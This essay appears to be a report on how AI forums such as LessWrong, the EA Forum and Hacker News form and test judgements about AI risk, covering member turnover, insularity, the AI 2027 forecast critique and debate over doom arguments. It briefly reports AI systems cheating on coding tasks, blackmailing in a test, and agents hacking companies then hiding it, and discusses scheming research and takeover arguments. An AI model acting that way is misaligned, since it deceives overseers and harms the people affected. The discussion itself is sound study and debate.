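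Suppose the mean answer in a forum's survey rises from 37% to 50% in a year. The members who stayed averaged 43.75% in the first survey and 46% in the second. Departures account for 6.75 points of the 13-point rise, changed minds for 2.25 and arrivals for 4. You still couldn't tell from the survey whether the members who changed their minds heard good arguments or just spent a year among people who agreed with them.

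### Two communities that moved

Some of the best evidence on this comes from two communities that left Reddit under pressure. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a forum for men who believed their looks condemned them to loneliness. Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017 and stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting in February 2020. Leaders of both communities set up their own websites and encouraged members to follow. The study used more than 6 million posts to compare the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after.

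Both communities shrank when they moved from Reddit to new sites. The move cut average daily posts by 55% for r/The_Donald and 73% for r/Incels, and fewer newcomers arrived. But people on the new sites posted more often than the average member had on Reddit, perhaps because the move had motivated them.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched people who kept the same username after the move from Reddit, finding 8,651 on the Trump site and 286 on the incel site. In the period before the move, the matched Trump supporters had written an average of 127 posts each on Reddit, compared with 37 for the whole community. Afterward, they typically posted a little over half as much as before. The new site was busier per person because casual members had dropped out, much as evaporative cooling would predict.

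Departures don't explain the change in tone, however. Among the matched Trump supporters, who were the same people before and after, the share of posts that Google's software rated as highly toxic rose by about 32%. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the loss of Reddit's moderation caused this rise. The matched incels showed a smaller rise of about 10%, which could have been due to chance.

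That comparison included only people who had written at least one toxic post both before and after the move, so it doesn't describe the most polite members. It also measures hostility instead of belief. A forum's members could become certain that AI will kill everyone, or that it's harmless, without being rude. The people in the comparison also moved together, with their leaders' encouragement, whereas a sceptic who gives up on LessWrong probably just stops visiting.

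### Ten communities that grew

Old members of a forum often say that newcomers ruined it, which is what Zhang's theory predicts. *Better When It Was Smaller?* (Lin, Salehi and colleagues, 2017) tested this on ten subreddits that Reddit's staff had added to the list new users followed automatically. One of them, r/NotTheOnion, grew from about 240,000 subscribers to more than 3 million in a year. Reddit's staff usually decided which subreddits to add, so the researchers could study sudden growth that the communities hadn't chosen.

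Lin and colleagues found little sign of decline across more than 45 million comments. The average comment's score fell by about a third of a point around the time of the change, then rose to about a third of a point above its old level over the following year. Complaints about bad posts became slightly rarer, and the communities' topics didn't become more like those on the rest of Reddit. Scores were higher in months when moderators removed more comments. They cite an earlier study of one of the ten communities, r/NoSleep, which credited its survival to consistent enforcement by its leaders, moderation by ordinary members, and software that supported the rules.

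This is good evidence that growth doesn't have to ruin a forum, but weaker evidence that the best members stayed. A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, so a larger audience can raise the score even if readers don't like the comment any better. The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't separate old members from new ones. Unhappy old members could have left, and a larger number of satisfied newcomers would have hidden their departure.

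As the communities grew, their members commented on a smaller share of the posts. On a forum that discusses AI risk, an expert's careful post could therefore get no replies even though more people than ever could have replied. That expert may then leave, however good the average comment is.

### When almost nobody leaves

Groups can also become more extreme without losing many people. At the end of 2011, a LessWrong member raised the case of a breakaway Mormon sect whose imprisoned leader had banned bicycles, trampolines and children's toys. Only about 1% of the sect had left. Losing 1% of a group can't move its average opinion by more than one point on a scale from 0 to 100, even if everyone who left was at one end and everyone who stayed was at the other.

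The member imagined a magnet on the line between scepticism and fanaticism, pushing sceptics out of the group and believers further in. If that is right, the believers themselves must have become more fanatical, so evaporative cooling, in which sceptics leave and believers remain, explains at most a small part of the group's shift. But followers who obey a leader's stricter orders don't necessarily believe more strongly. They may be afraid of losing their families.

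A member of LessWrong has described how views about AI could harden in a similar way even if nobody leaves. You can usually see how to repair a mistake in an argument for your own side, so it doesn't make you less confident, but you don't know how to repair an opponent's mistake, so it looks like a serious flaw. Someone who reads both sides every day can therefore become steadily more confident in what they already thought. This member suggested asking some optimists to help choose the posts that LessWrong promotes. That would give dissenters' best arguments a better chance of being read by the people who stay, though it wouldn't keep dissenters from leaving.

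### Which way would AI push a forum?

LessWrong could lose members who think its fears about AI are exaggerated, which would make its members look more worried on average. Hacker News could lose people who are frightened by AI and don't enjoy a front page full of product launches, which would make its members look less worried. It could also lose people who are tired of the subject. Their departure might shift the average either way, because people who are tired of AI can think it's dangerous or think it's hype.

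A dissenter who changes forums can also create a false impression of growing alarm. Suppose a LessWrong member who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% moves from a forum where the average estimate is 37% to one where it is 5%. The average rises on both forums, although nobody has become more worried.

No survey or activity count has been found that shows whether any of this is happening. The Centre for Effective Altruism's figures for people who logged in to the EA Forum barely changed between 2024 and 2025, but they don't show what those people thought about AI. A steady total can hide a large imbalance, as a simple model from Lin and colleagues helps to show. They suppose that each month a fraction *p* of the active members leave and *c* new ones arrive:

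next month's members = (1 − *p*) × this month's members + *c*

If *c* people join a community each month and a fraction *p* of its members leave, it stops growing at *c*/*p* members, because arrivals then equal departures. This formula was meant for a forum's total size, but it also works for each side of an argument. Suppose 100 sceptics and 100 worried people join every month, and 10% of the sceptics leave each month but only 5% of the worried members do. The forum settles at 1,000 sceptics and 2,000 worried members. Each side then loses 100 people a month, so anyone who counted departures without comparing the rates would conclude that the forum treated both sides equally.

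People's reasons for leaving also complicate the question. In early 2025, a member of the EA Forum explained why they no longer felt part of effective altruism. They disagreed with predictions that AGI would come soon and were unhappy that the subject had come to dominate the forum. They also listed about eight other reasons, including responses to sexual harassment, excuses for racism, and jargon that outsiders could not follow. A forum could lose a sceptic about AI for reasons unrelated to AI, and its average view on AI would shift as much as if they had left over that disagreement.

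The idea of evaporative cooling is also easy to apply without checking. In December 2022, an EA Forum member posted *EA is probably undergoing "Evaporative Cooling" right now*. Six days later, another post that linked to Yudkowsky's essay was titled *Be less trusting of intuitive arguments about social phenomena*. That is good advice here. It's plausible that sceptics leave LessWrong faster than believers do, but we would need to count who leaves to know.

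### People who never join

Departures may matter less than who joins. Someone who finds the case for AI risk absurd probably won't spend years arguing against it on a forum. If they never join, no record of departures will include them.

In *Fieldbuilding and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how people enter the AI safety community. They looked at four activities: building a community through forums and career advice, forecasting AI, publishing safety research, and running prize competitions. They argued that these activities support each other and have joined several overlapping groups into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what is true.

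They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who reads a book about superintelligence with a student group, finds the forums, and takes a job building language models. In the evenings, the student reads safety papers posted on the forums. The same community has introduced the student to the problem, given the career advice and supplied much of the evidence, although nobody has pressured the student or hidden anything.

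According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues found in an ethnography, a study based on close observation of a group, that tight networks and shared jargon help the community gain influence but also create a risk that everyone ends up thinking alike. They also noted the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation.

The study explains how such a monoculture could form, but it doesn't measure how much people in the community actually agree, or how many dissenters have left. By design, it also doesn't examine neighbouring communities in depth. Many sciences have close networks, jargon and career ladders, so showing that AI safety is unusual would require a comparison. AI ethics, whose members concentrate on present harms such as discrimination, is an obvious candidate. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*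 (2025) treats the two fields as silos with different motives, even where they use the same words.

The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power, whose editors also criticized academic publishing. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that they argued the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. If they are right, moving the discussion from forums to academic journals would replace the pressures of forums with different ones.

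### How insular is AI safety?

Celia Ford makes the charge of insularity more directly in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. She writes that AI safety researchers share funders, offices, friends and partners, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Coefficient Giving, a funder with close ties to effective altruism, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. She argues that people in such a small world can mistake groupthink for truth, and that a few ideas can dominate everyone's priorities.

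Ford reports that someone who wants to join the Alignment Forum must first earn significant trust from its existing members, usually by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough. These members are probably good at recognising competent work, but they may also find it easier to trust people who share their assumptions.

Some experts don't want to join. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote on LessWrong that certain claims popular there lead established academics to think its members are very confident and know very little. He also listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing in ordinary machine learning venues: everyone they want to talk to already works with them, they don't know how to write such papers, and they are too busy. The first reason is the most worrying, because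 a critic they have never met may notice something their colleagues have all missed.

Problems arise when the two groups don't read each other. According to Ford, researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out what happens inside an AI model) keep rediscovering existing methods. Ford also quotes a paper on "scheming", the possibility that an AI secretly pursues its own goals. The paper warns that a small, overlapping set of researchers wrote most of the papers claiming to find scheming, and compares this with research on ape language fifty years ago, when confirmation bias led researchers astray.

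Ford also fairly presents the case for forums. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told her that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science is also suffering because overworked reviewers increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum offer quick, detailed discussion that is rare in traditional venues. A researcher who posts there could learn about a serious mistake within a day, as long as someone who would notice it still reads the forum.

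Her article shows that people in the field are closely connected, but not that they agree. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but the interviewers found more opposition to the standard views than they had expected. Seventeen people can't represent a whole field, but their answers are evidence against the idea that everyone in it thinks alike.

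Transformer's funding also complicates a simple version of the charge, because most of the publication's money comes from Coefficient Giving, the funder Ford names. So the community does pay for some criticism of itself, although this also shows how hard it can be to find a critic with no connection to it.

### Do people look equally hard for arguments on both sides?

A forum could keep every sceptic and still have a lopsided debate if few people had worked on the sceptics' case. Sempere (2023) argues in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* that a small, intelligent community has spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments that AGI is dangerous, and he knows of no community that has spent as much time looking for arguments against.

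Sempere, a forecaster, puts the chance of doom at around 10%. He is arguing against people who say 80%, or who treat catastrophe as all but certain. He wrote partly in reaction to views he met in circles around LessWrong from 2016 to 2019, and he admits that perhaps nobody holds exactly those views now.

His essay draws a comparison with people who defend Christianity professionally, which came up in a discussion among his forecasting team. These defenders far outnumber full-time opponents, so they have an answer to every common objection, and their opponents often haven't heard the answers. They can sincerely feel that they win every argument. This doesn't show that Christianity is false, since defenders of evolution have similar resources. But if the people working on a question are mostly sympathetic to one side, that side's seemingly better arguments are weaker evidence than you'd think.

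The same thing can happen in individual conversations. An engineer may reject the case for AI doom because progress looks slow from inside the industry, while a neuroscientist rejects it because brains seem much harder to imitate than the argument assumes. Someone who has studied the subject for years can answer each of them separately, so each sceptic loses the argument and nobody weighs their objections together. Sempere also felt social pressure to treat a well-known rebuttal as having settled a question, when he wanted to give some weight to both sides.

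One person who replied to Sempere thought the imbalance mattered much less than he suggested. People have argued about AI risk for a long time, and extra effort achieves less when looking for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose each side has a fixed number of good arguments, and each year of one person's work finds a fifth of the remaining ones. If ten people work on the case for danger and one works on the case against, after a year the first side has found 89% of its arguments and the second 20%. After ten years, the first side has found nearly all of its arguments and the second has found 89%.

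That only works if someone keeps looking for opposing arguments and the number of arguments is fixed. Sempere doubts that early ideas about AI apply well to modern systems, which work differently from what many early writers imagined. Each big change in the technology can create new arguments on both sides, and the side with more people will find its arguments first.

The same reply pointed out that the pressure outside these communities is mostly to dismiss AI risk. The idea of machines killing everyone sounds like science fiction, and many people reject it without much thought. The point is fair, but these quick dismissals don't correct the imbalance on LessWrong, because they rarely contain arguments that would change an informed person's mind. A forum whose members mostly build AI products could have the reverse of Sempere's problem, with far more people looking for reasons to relax than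 looking hard for reasons to worry.

More people have worked on the other side since 2023. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews the unstated assumptions behind arguments that AI threatens human existence. It appeared in an academic journal, *AI and Ethics*, so it will help the forums only if someone brings it there and members engage with it. The reception of Ahmed and colleagues' study wasn't encouraging. When someone posted its abstract on LessWrong, the replies included a complaint that the introduction was hard to read and a suggestion to improve the formatting.

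### Dissent that wins votes

The forums' defenders can point to a lot of criticism that members have published and upvoted. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, a 2022 post on the EA Forum, has 601 points. *Motivation gaps: Why so much EA criticism is hostile and lazy*, from 2024, has 219 there and 70 on LessWrong. Sempere published his essay on the EA Forum too, and someone who works at 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, agreed with much of it. They said worries like Sempere's were part of why they put the risk at around 5%, lower than the estimates of the experts whose arguments had persuaded them.

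These examples show that the forums don't suppress all criticism. They are weaker evidence that someone can safely reject the central belief that AI is dangerous. The two with the highest scores are about the movement itself, and members may enjoy criticism of how it recruits people while disliking an argument that AI isn't dangerous. Sempere did write about the danger, but still thought it was real. Neither these popular posts nor the famous critiques by Karnofsky and Christiano show how many other critics wrote once, got a poor reception and left.

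An outside researcher could check this from public posts. They could pair each new member who argued that AI risk is overstated with one who joined in the same month and wrote an equally careful post arguing that it is serious. Judges from outside the forum would have to rate the posts without seeing their scores. The researcher could then count how many people in each group were still writing a year later. If the sceptics had left more often even when their posts were well received, the votes wouldn't be the main problem, and it would be worth asking the ones who left why.

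## How well have the forums judged AI so far?

If a forum loses its best critics, its judgement of AI should get worse over time. This is hard to check because the predictions come from individual members, who contradict each other.

### Why a forum is hard to score

Individual comments are weak evidence of how well a forum has judged AI. Suppose fifty members each name a different year, from 2020 to 2069, for the arrival of human-level AI. If it arrives in that period, one of them will be right, and people will link to that comment for years even if it was a guess. Critics can likewise pick out a comment that proved wrong to make the forum's members look foolish. Most readers also never comment, so a thread doesn't show what they expected.

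In a fair test, researchers would write down which comments made a prediction, what would count as a hit, and by what date, before looking up what happened. They would take every comment from the chosen threads, or a random sample, instead of the ones people remember. They would also need a baseline. If 95% of members correctly predicted that next year's best model would beat this year's, they would have done no better than someone who knew only that models usually improve.

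Unlike forecasting tournaments, forum threads rarely fix their questions in advance. To find out whether votes help, researchers would also have to compare upvoted comments with the rest. Hacker News hides comment scores, so outsiders would have to use a comment's position on the page instead.

In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) took all 930 front-page stories from December 2015 and had a language model grade the people who commented on them. This took about an hour and cost $58. One of the threads, about the launch of OpenAI, had 1,107 points and 376 comments (*HN Time Capsule*, 2015).

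Grading a whole month avoids the problem of picking memorable threads. But the model chose which claims to grade with the outcomes already available to it, and it had no baseline to compare the grades with. The resulting ranking, *Hall of Fame*, mixes predictions with other kinds of contributions. One member got an A+ for correctly predicting the first big customer for reused rocket boosters. Another got a B+ for remarks about restaurants that the model described as "not strongly testable", and a third got a C for submitting an article without predicting anything. Many of the top grades went to explanations of programming languages and security that were correct in 2015 and still are. Those grades are good evidence that some members know their fields, but weaker evidence that they can predict events ten years ahead.

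### The AlexNet thread

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a contest for programs that label photographs, with an error rate of 15.3% against the runner-up's 26.2%. The result helped start the current AI boom. Hacker News members discussed it at the time. In a 2025 thread about Perkel's count of AI stories, one member linked to the old discussion. Another remarked on its "crowd of NN [neural network] doubters" and added that the commenters' foresight hadn't improved since.

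If that description is fair, many members missed one of the most important results in the history of AI. But the member chose this thread because neural networks later succeeded. People seldom revisit old threads in which the doubters were right that a technique would fail. Neither member counted the doubters or checked whether they got more votes than the believers.

Hacker News may have done no worse than professionals in the field, some of whom were just as doubtful. Around the same time, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and his collaborators. The reviewers objected that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

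Commenters in the 2025 thread disagreed even about how users were voting on comments about AI at the time. One said that criticising AI brought downvotes, and another said that praising it did. A third said that their own comments against AI, of which there were quite a few, had all received more upvotes than downvotes.

### A talk that compared AI risk to a religion

In 2016 the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He mocked the fear that an AI will improve itself until nobody can control it. Much of his case was that the idea, like many religions, comes with promises of immortality and warnings of an apocalypse, so clever people should be suspicious of how convincing they find it.

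The talk got over 800 points on Hacker News, but a LessWrong member who looked at the comments there found them mostly critical. This can happen because only people who liked the talk could add points, while those who disliked it had to say so in the comments.

One LessWrong member agreed that AI risk's resemblance to a religion is evidence against it, since ideas that resemble religions often turn out to be wrong, but argued that you can only use this evidence once. If you think one in ten ideas of this kind is true, you might start with a 10% chance that AI risk is real. Finding six more ways in which it resembles a religion should barely change that estimate, because you have already counted the resemblance. You then have to look at the arguments themselves.

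This was a good reply, and it conceded more than someone dismissing the talk as obscure would have. Someone else doubted that LessWrong needed a reply, since Hacker News commenters had already criticised the talk. The first member answered that it would reach many people who never read those comments.

Few of the people Cegłowski mocked in 2016 expected AI to destroy humanity within ten years, so the fact that it hasn't supports neither side. He also made a claim that can be checked, that AI was succeeding because researchers trained fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data, not because programs were improving themselves. This described the next several years well, but it fits 2026 less well, now that AI systems help write the code for their successors.

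### Reflection 70B

Members of r/LocalLLaMA had an easier claim to check in September 2024. Matt Shumer, who ran the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the world's top open model and published test scores to support the claim. He also released the model's files, so anyone with enough hardware could run it.

People were excited at first, but within days members and independent testers reported that Reflection's files performed much worse than Shumer had claimed. Some people compared the files with Meta's models and concluded that Reflection was a lightly modified version of an older Meta model than the one he had named. A version that Shumer hosted himself performed better, but members who probed it accused him of secretly passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude.

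Shumer apologised. About a month later, his collaborator on the model published a post-mortem, reporting lower scores on some of the tests, blaming a bug in the testing code, and denying the accusation about Claude. So the forum was right within a week that the downloadable model didn't live up to the announcement, which was what mattered most to its members. The forum's explanation of why the hosted version did better is less certain.

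Nobody had to trust an expert or a popular member to reach that conclusion, because the claim was specific, the files were public, and hundreds of people had the equipment and motive to test them. The argument over Apple's puzzles on Hacker News also went well, since anyone could check a claim against the paper.

### An error in the AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025 a group that included Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks. None of the authors had 2027 as their median forecast, but they argued that it was plausible and published a model to support this. The model estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply.

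Two months later, titotal (2025), a computational physicist, examined the model's code as well as its written explanation in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* and found several faults. The most striking concerned a growth curve.

The simpler version of the model relies on time horizons, which the evaluation group METR measures. An AI with a time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person an hour. The model starts with a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and estimates when it will reach the length needed for a superhuman coder. One forecaster put that length at about six weeks of work, and Lifland put it at ten years.

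The forecasters gave roughly 40% of the weight to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and every later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for *n* doublings is then:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(*n*−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months

As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks towards zero, so the total never passes 45 months, however many doublings you ask for.

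| Doublings | Time horizon | Months after the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 0 |
| 2 | 1 hour | 8.6 |
| 10 | about 6 weeks of work | 29.3 |
| 20 | about 130 years of work | 39.5 |
| 40 | about 137 million years of work | 44.3 |

The curve reaches infinity at 45 months, which makes the starting point almost irrelevant. An AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would need about 36 extra doublings to reach six weeks of work, but on this curve they add only about 15 months. A Reddit user entered 15 nanoseconds into the simulation, which mixes this curve with slower ones. The median arrival date was 2035, but the most common date was still the middle of 2026.

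A curve that breaks down eventually can still be useful for a few years, as titotal acknowledged. AI 2027 therefore needed good evidence for its particular curve, and METR's 11 data points couldn't provide it. titotal fitted two curves to those points, one of the type AI 2027 used and one that grows more gently, each with three adjustable numbers. Both matched the past data about equally well, but by 2030 the first predicted an infinite time horizon and the second predicted a horizon of a few months.

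Another fault was an ordinary bug. The model assumes that AI speeds up AI research. When titotal ran it backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools made it only 3–30% faster. The forecasters had also been sharing a graph that their model hadn't produced, and had described a new AI system as consistent with that graph.

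### What the forums did with the critique

Members voted titotal's critique up to 286 points on the EA Forum and 369 on LessWrong, even though many LessWrong members admired the forecast it attacked. Lifland had checked a draft for factual errors. He replied within five hours of publication, accepted several of the criticisms and offered titotal $500 for them.

Other replies disputed how much the faults mattered. The blogger thezvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, was grateful for the substance of the critique but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply on LessWrong, praised the technical work but found titotal too confident about the philosophical conclusions. Another member was less forgiving of the forecasters, arguing that you might as well draw a graph by hand if the curve is very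 sensitive to its settings and you pick the settings that feel right.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* gave a full answer months later. It confirmed the bug, and fixing it pushed back the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. With all the corrections from titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few from the forecasters themselves, the median with Lifland's settings went from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

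They still defended faster-than-exponential growth and said they should have given it more weight. An AI that is better than people at everything would beat them at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. They also argued that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to two. These are reasonable grounds for expecting doublings to speed up at some point, but not for concluding that the speed-up has already begun or that it is 10% per doubling.

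By the middle of 2026 the authors had come to prefer extrapolating uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they wrote that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", including that disagreements about the curve's shape lead to vastly different dates, which was much of titotal's complaint.

Kokotajlo's estimates show how the simple version works. He puts uplift at 2 today and thinks that uplift minus one doubles every five months. He expects AI to be able to replace a company's human coders at an uplift of about 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If today's uplift were only 1.2, it would take 33 months, so the starting point now makes a real difference, as it should.

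The critique improved the model but couldn't establish when superhuman coders would arrive, and titotal deliberately offered no rival forecast. Correcting the errors made the forecast later, but new evidence then made it earlier again. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace human coders moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

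### How the expectations look in 2026

AI 2027 has been graded by its own writers, who estimate that progress has run at roughly 70–90% of the speed in the story, depending on which measures they include. They think the early 2026 chapter, on coding automation, was very accurate. The mid-2026 chapter was less accurate, because China hadn't merged its AI projects into one national effort and AI companies' security was weaker than in the story. The scenario's biggest miss was how much public attention AI would get.

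The forecasters graded their own predictions, so the grades may be generous, and they dropped some older predictions from this round. But they had published a detailed scenario with dates, so readers can dispute the grades, something most forum arguments don't allow. The scenario predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, but it was much closer than a forecast of stagnation would have been.

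The fastest versions of the model have already proved wrong. titotal drew six curves that were defensible given the 2025 data, and on two of them AI passed the lower threshold for a superhuman coder by mid-2026. One used a forecaster's median settings. In their mid-2026 update, the forecasters still placed even a slightly easier milestone in the future.

Some sceptics' expectations have proved less accurate. In a LessWrong thread from the early days of ChatGPT, one member compared the site to a community obsessed with the dangers of time travel. They thought the claim that AI could improve itself at all was extraordinarily weak, and pointed out that nobody could give ChatGPT the source code of a file-compression program and get better compression. They also scoffed at the idea that an AI could hack any computer system.

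By April 2026, Anthropic staff estimated in an internal survey that AI made their coding about four times as fast. That is probably too high, since METR's study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought its figures were too low. Even a small speed-up means that AI is helping people build better AI. It doesn't show that an AI can redesign itself without them, so the member could still be right about that. On hacking, the AI 2027 team judged that Anthropic and OpenAI weren't yet secure against current AI agents. Those agents are still far from being able to hack anything, but they are a much more real threat than the science fiction the member had in mind.

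These are only a few expectations, and several are here because people remembered them. They can't give a success rate for either side.

### Can anything prove the worriers wrong?

Some critics say the central argument that AI will cause extinction can never be checked against events, as a forecast of coding ability can. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made this case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and they open the essay by noting that people tell them their work will destroy the world. They published it on the company's site in November 2025, and a member who liked it copied it to the EA Forum.

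In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives an AI strange preferences that nobody intended, much as evolution gave humans a taste for ice cream. Once such an AI is powerful enough, they say, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues object that the book supports this argument with parables instead of experiments. They ask for a theory that makes predictions about the weaker systems people can study now, not for a superintelligence that has already gone wrong.

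The book's online appendix lists real misbehaviour, such as models that cheated on coding tasks, blackmailed someone in a test, or praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do all these things, so the list fits a theory of human-like drives better than one of alien drives. They also reject the argument that a friendly AI may only be pretending. A colleague who brings cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, they argue, but it isn't reasonable to assume so without specific evidence.

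They think the comparison with evolution fails too. Evolution can change a brain only through genes, which contain nothing that the animal learns in its lifetime. They expect training to have more predictable results than evolution, as a human upbringing does, because it directly adjusts all the connections in a neural network.

Barnett and colleagues' last main objection is to the claim that humanity gets only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares say every safety method has to be in place before an AI becomes able to defeat us, and has to work the first time after that. Barnett and colleagues reply that power comes in degrees. For example, Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage, in which developers can see problems and fix them.

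### The replies on the EA Forum

One member replied that some dangers may not appear until AI is very capable, so a lack of evidence from weaker systems is to be expected whether or not the dangers are real. They argued that if a person can already think of a way to deceive an AI's trainers, a smarter AI might think of it too. They also complained that when researchers produce bad behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss the set-up as artificial.

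This is a fair defence of reasoning about things that haven't happened yet, but it only partly answers Barnett and colleagues because it leaves open which observations would count against the theory. Observing weak systems provides little evidence for or against a theory that predicts bad behaviour from strong systems but is compatible with either good or bad behaviour from weak ones.

Another member argued that it hardly matters whether AI's preferences are alien. A human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, because that person would probably want selfish things. The essay offers a partial answer, which is that harmful behaviour is rare in both people and AI, but rarity is less comforting when a single failure could be catastrophic.

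The list of misbehaviour doesn't help much in choosing between the two theories. If human-like drives and alien drives make cheating on a coding test equally likely, a model's cheating doesn't favour either theory. The two sides would have to find a test on which they expect different results and write down their predictions before running it.

### Which claims can people test in time?

| Claim | How people could test it before a catastrophe |
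|---|---|
| AI will be able to replace human coders by a certain year | Wait for the date |
| Today's safety training will still work on more capable models | Apply it to each new generation and count the failures |
| AI will gain power gradually enough for people to correct mistakes | Look for sudden jumps between generations, and for problems that developers failed to fix |
| An AI that could defeat everyone would do it | No direct test exists |

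The last row is also a problem for Barnett and colleagues. They infer from experience with cars, planes and chatbots that developers will be able to keep fixing AI as it grows more powerful. But none of those technologies could defeat its makers, so the final step of their argument is no easier to test than Yudkowsky and Soares's.

The rows above it still matter, because Barnett and colleagues wrote that the most plausible risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents had hacked into companies and tried to hide what they had done. That falls far short of an attempt to kill everyone, but by the essay's standard, people should now take loss of control more seriously than they did in 2025. If developers stop such incidents in the next few generations of models, that should count in favour of Barnett and colleagues.

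The forums look strongest on claims that a stranger can check within days using public files, code or a paper. r/LocalLLaMA caught exaggerated claims about a model, and LessWrong and the EA Forum promoted a long attack on a forecast their members liked. There is almost no comparable evidence about how well they judge the risk of catastrophe, and skill at finding bugs may not carry over. One EA Forum member replied to the essay by offering bets of up to $10,000 against AI arriving soon. Such bets would at least leave a record, though anyone who correctly bet on extinction would be unable to collect.

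## Does discussion make a group's judgement better?

Experiments can test whether discussion itself improves a group's judgement. Researchers ask people for an estimate, let them talk or see each other's answers, ask them again, and compare both sets of answers with the truth. The forums' record doesn't allow this comparison, because nobody wrote down what members believed before they read a thread.

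### Why averaging works, and when it stops working

Suppose five members of a forum guess what percentage a new model will score on a test. They guess 40, 50, 65, 75 and 85, and the model scores 60. The guesses miss by 15 points on average, but the average guess is 63, which misses by only 3 because the low and high guesses mostly cancel out.

The relationship becomes exact if you square the errors:

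(average guess − truth)² = average of (guess − truth)² − average of (guess − average guess)²

In this example, the equation is 9 = 275 − 266. The last term, which researchers call diversity, measures how spread out the guesses are. A group's average can therefore be accurate because the members know the answer or because they are wrong in different ways.

Averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone shares. If all five members had read the same misleading preview and guessed 15 points higher, their guesses would be just as spread out, but the average would be 78. Adding members wouldn't help much if they shared the same mistake. If each guess typically misses by 20 points and the errors are independent, the average of 100 guesses typically misses by 2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average typically misses by about 10, and a million more guesses would barely improve it.

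Discussion can help or harm such a group. If one member points out that the model scored 61 on an almost identical test, everyone can move their guesses to 61. But if the member who guessed 85 is the best known and the others copy him, they all miss by 25 points, and their agreement makes his guess look confirmed.

### When people see each other's guesses

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested very mild social influence on 144 students in Zurich. The students, in groups of 12, answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the country recorded in 2006. Each student sat in a separate cubicle and answered every question five times, earning up to 1.40 francs for each answer close to the truth. Between answers, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's individual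 answers for another two, and nothing for the other two.

Seeing other people's answers drew the guesses together without significantly reducing the group's error. It also left the truth further from the middle of the guesses. Groups that saw others' answers scored about one point lower on a scale where 6 means the truth lies between the two middle guesses and 0 means it lies outside all twelve. The students nevertheless became more confident.

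A person may learn something from reading what others think even when the group's average doesn't improve. If the guesses become less spread out and the group's error stays the same, the formula above implies that the members have become more accurate on average. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) makes this point and cites a reanalysis of the Zurich data that confirmed it.

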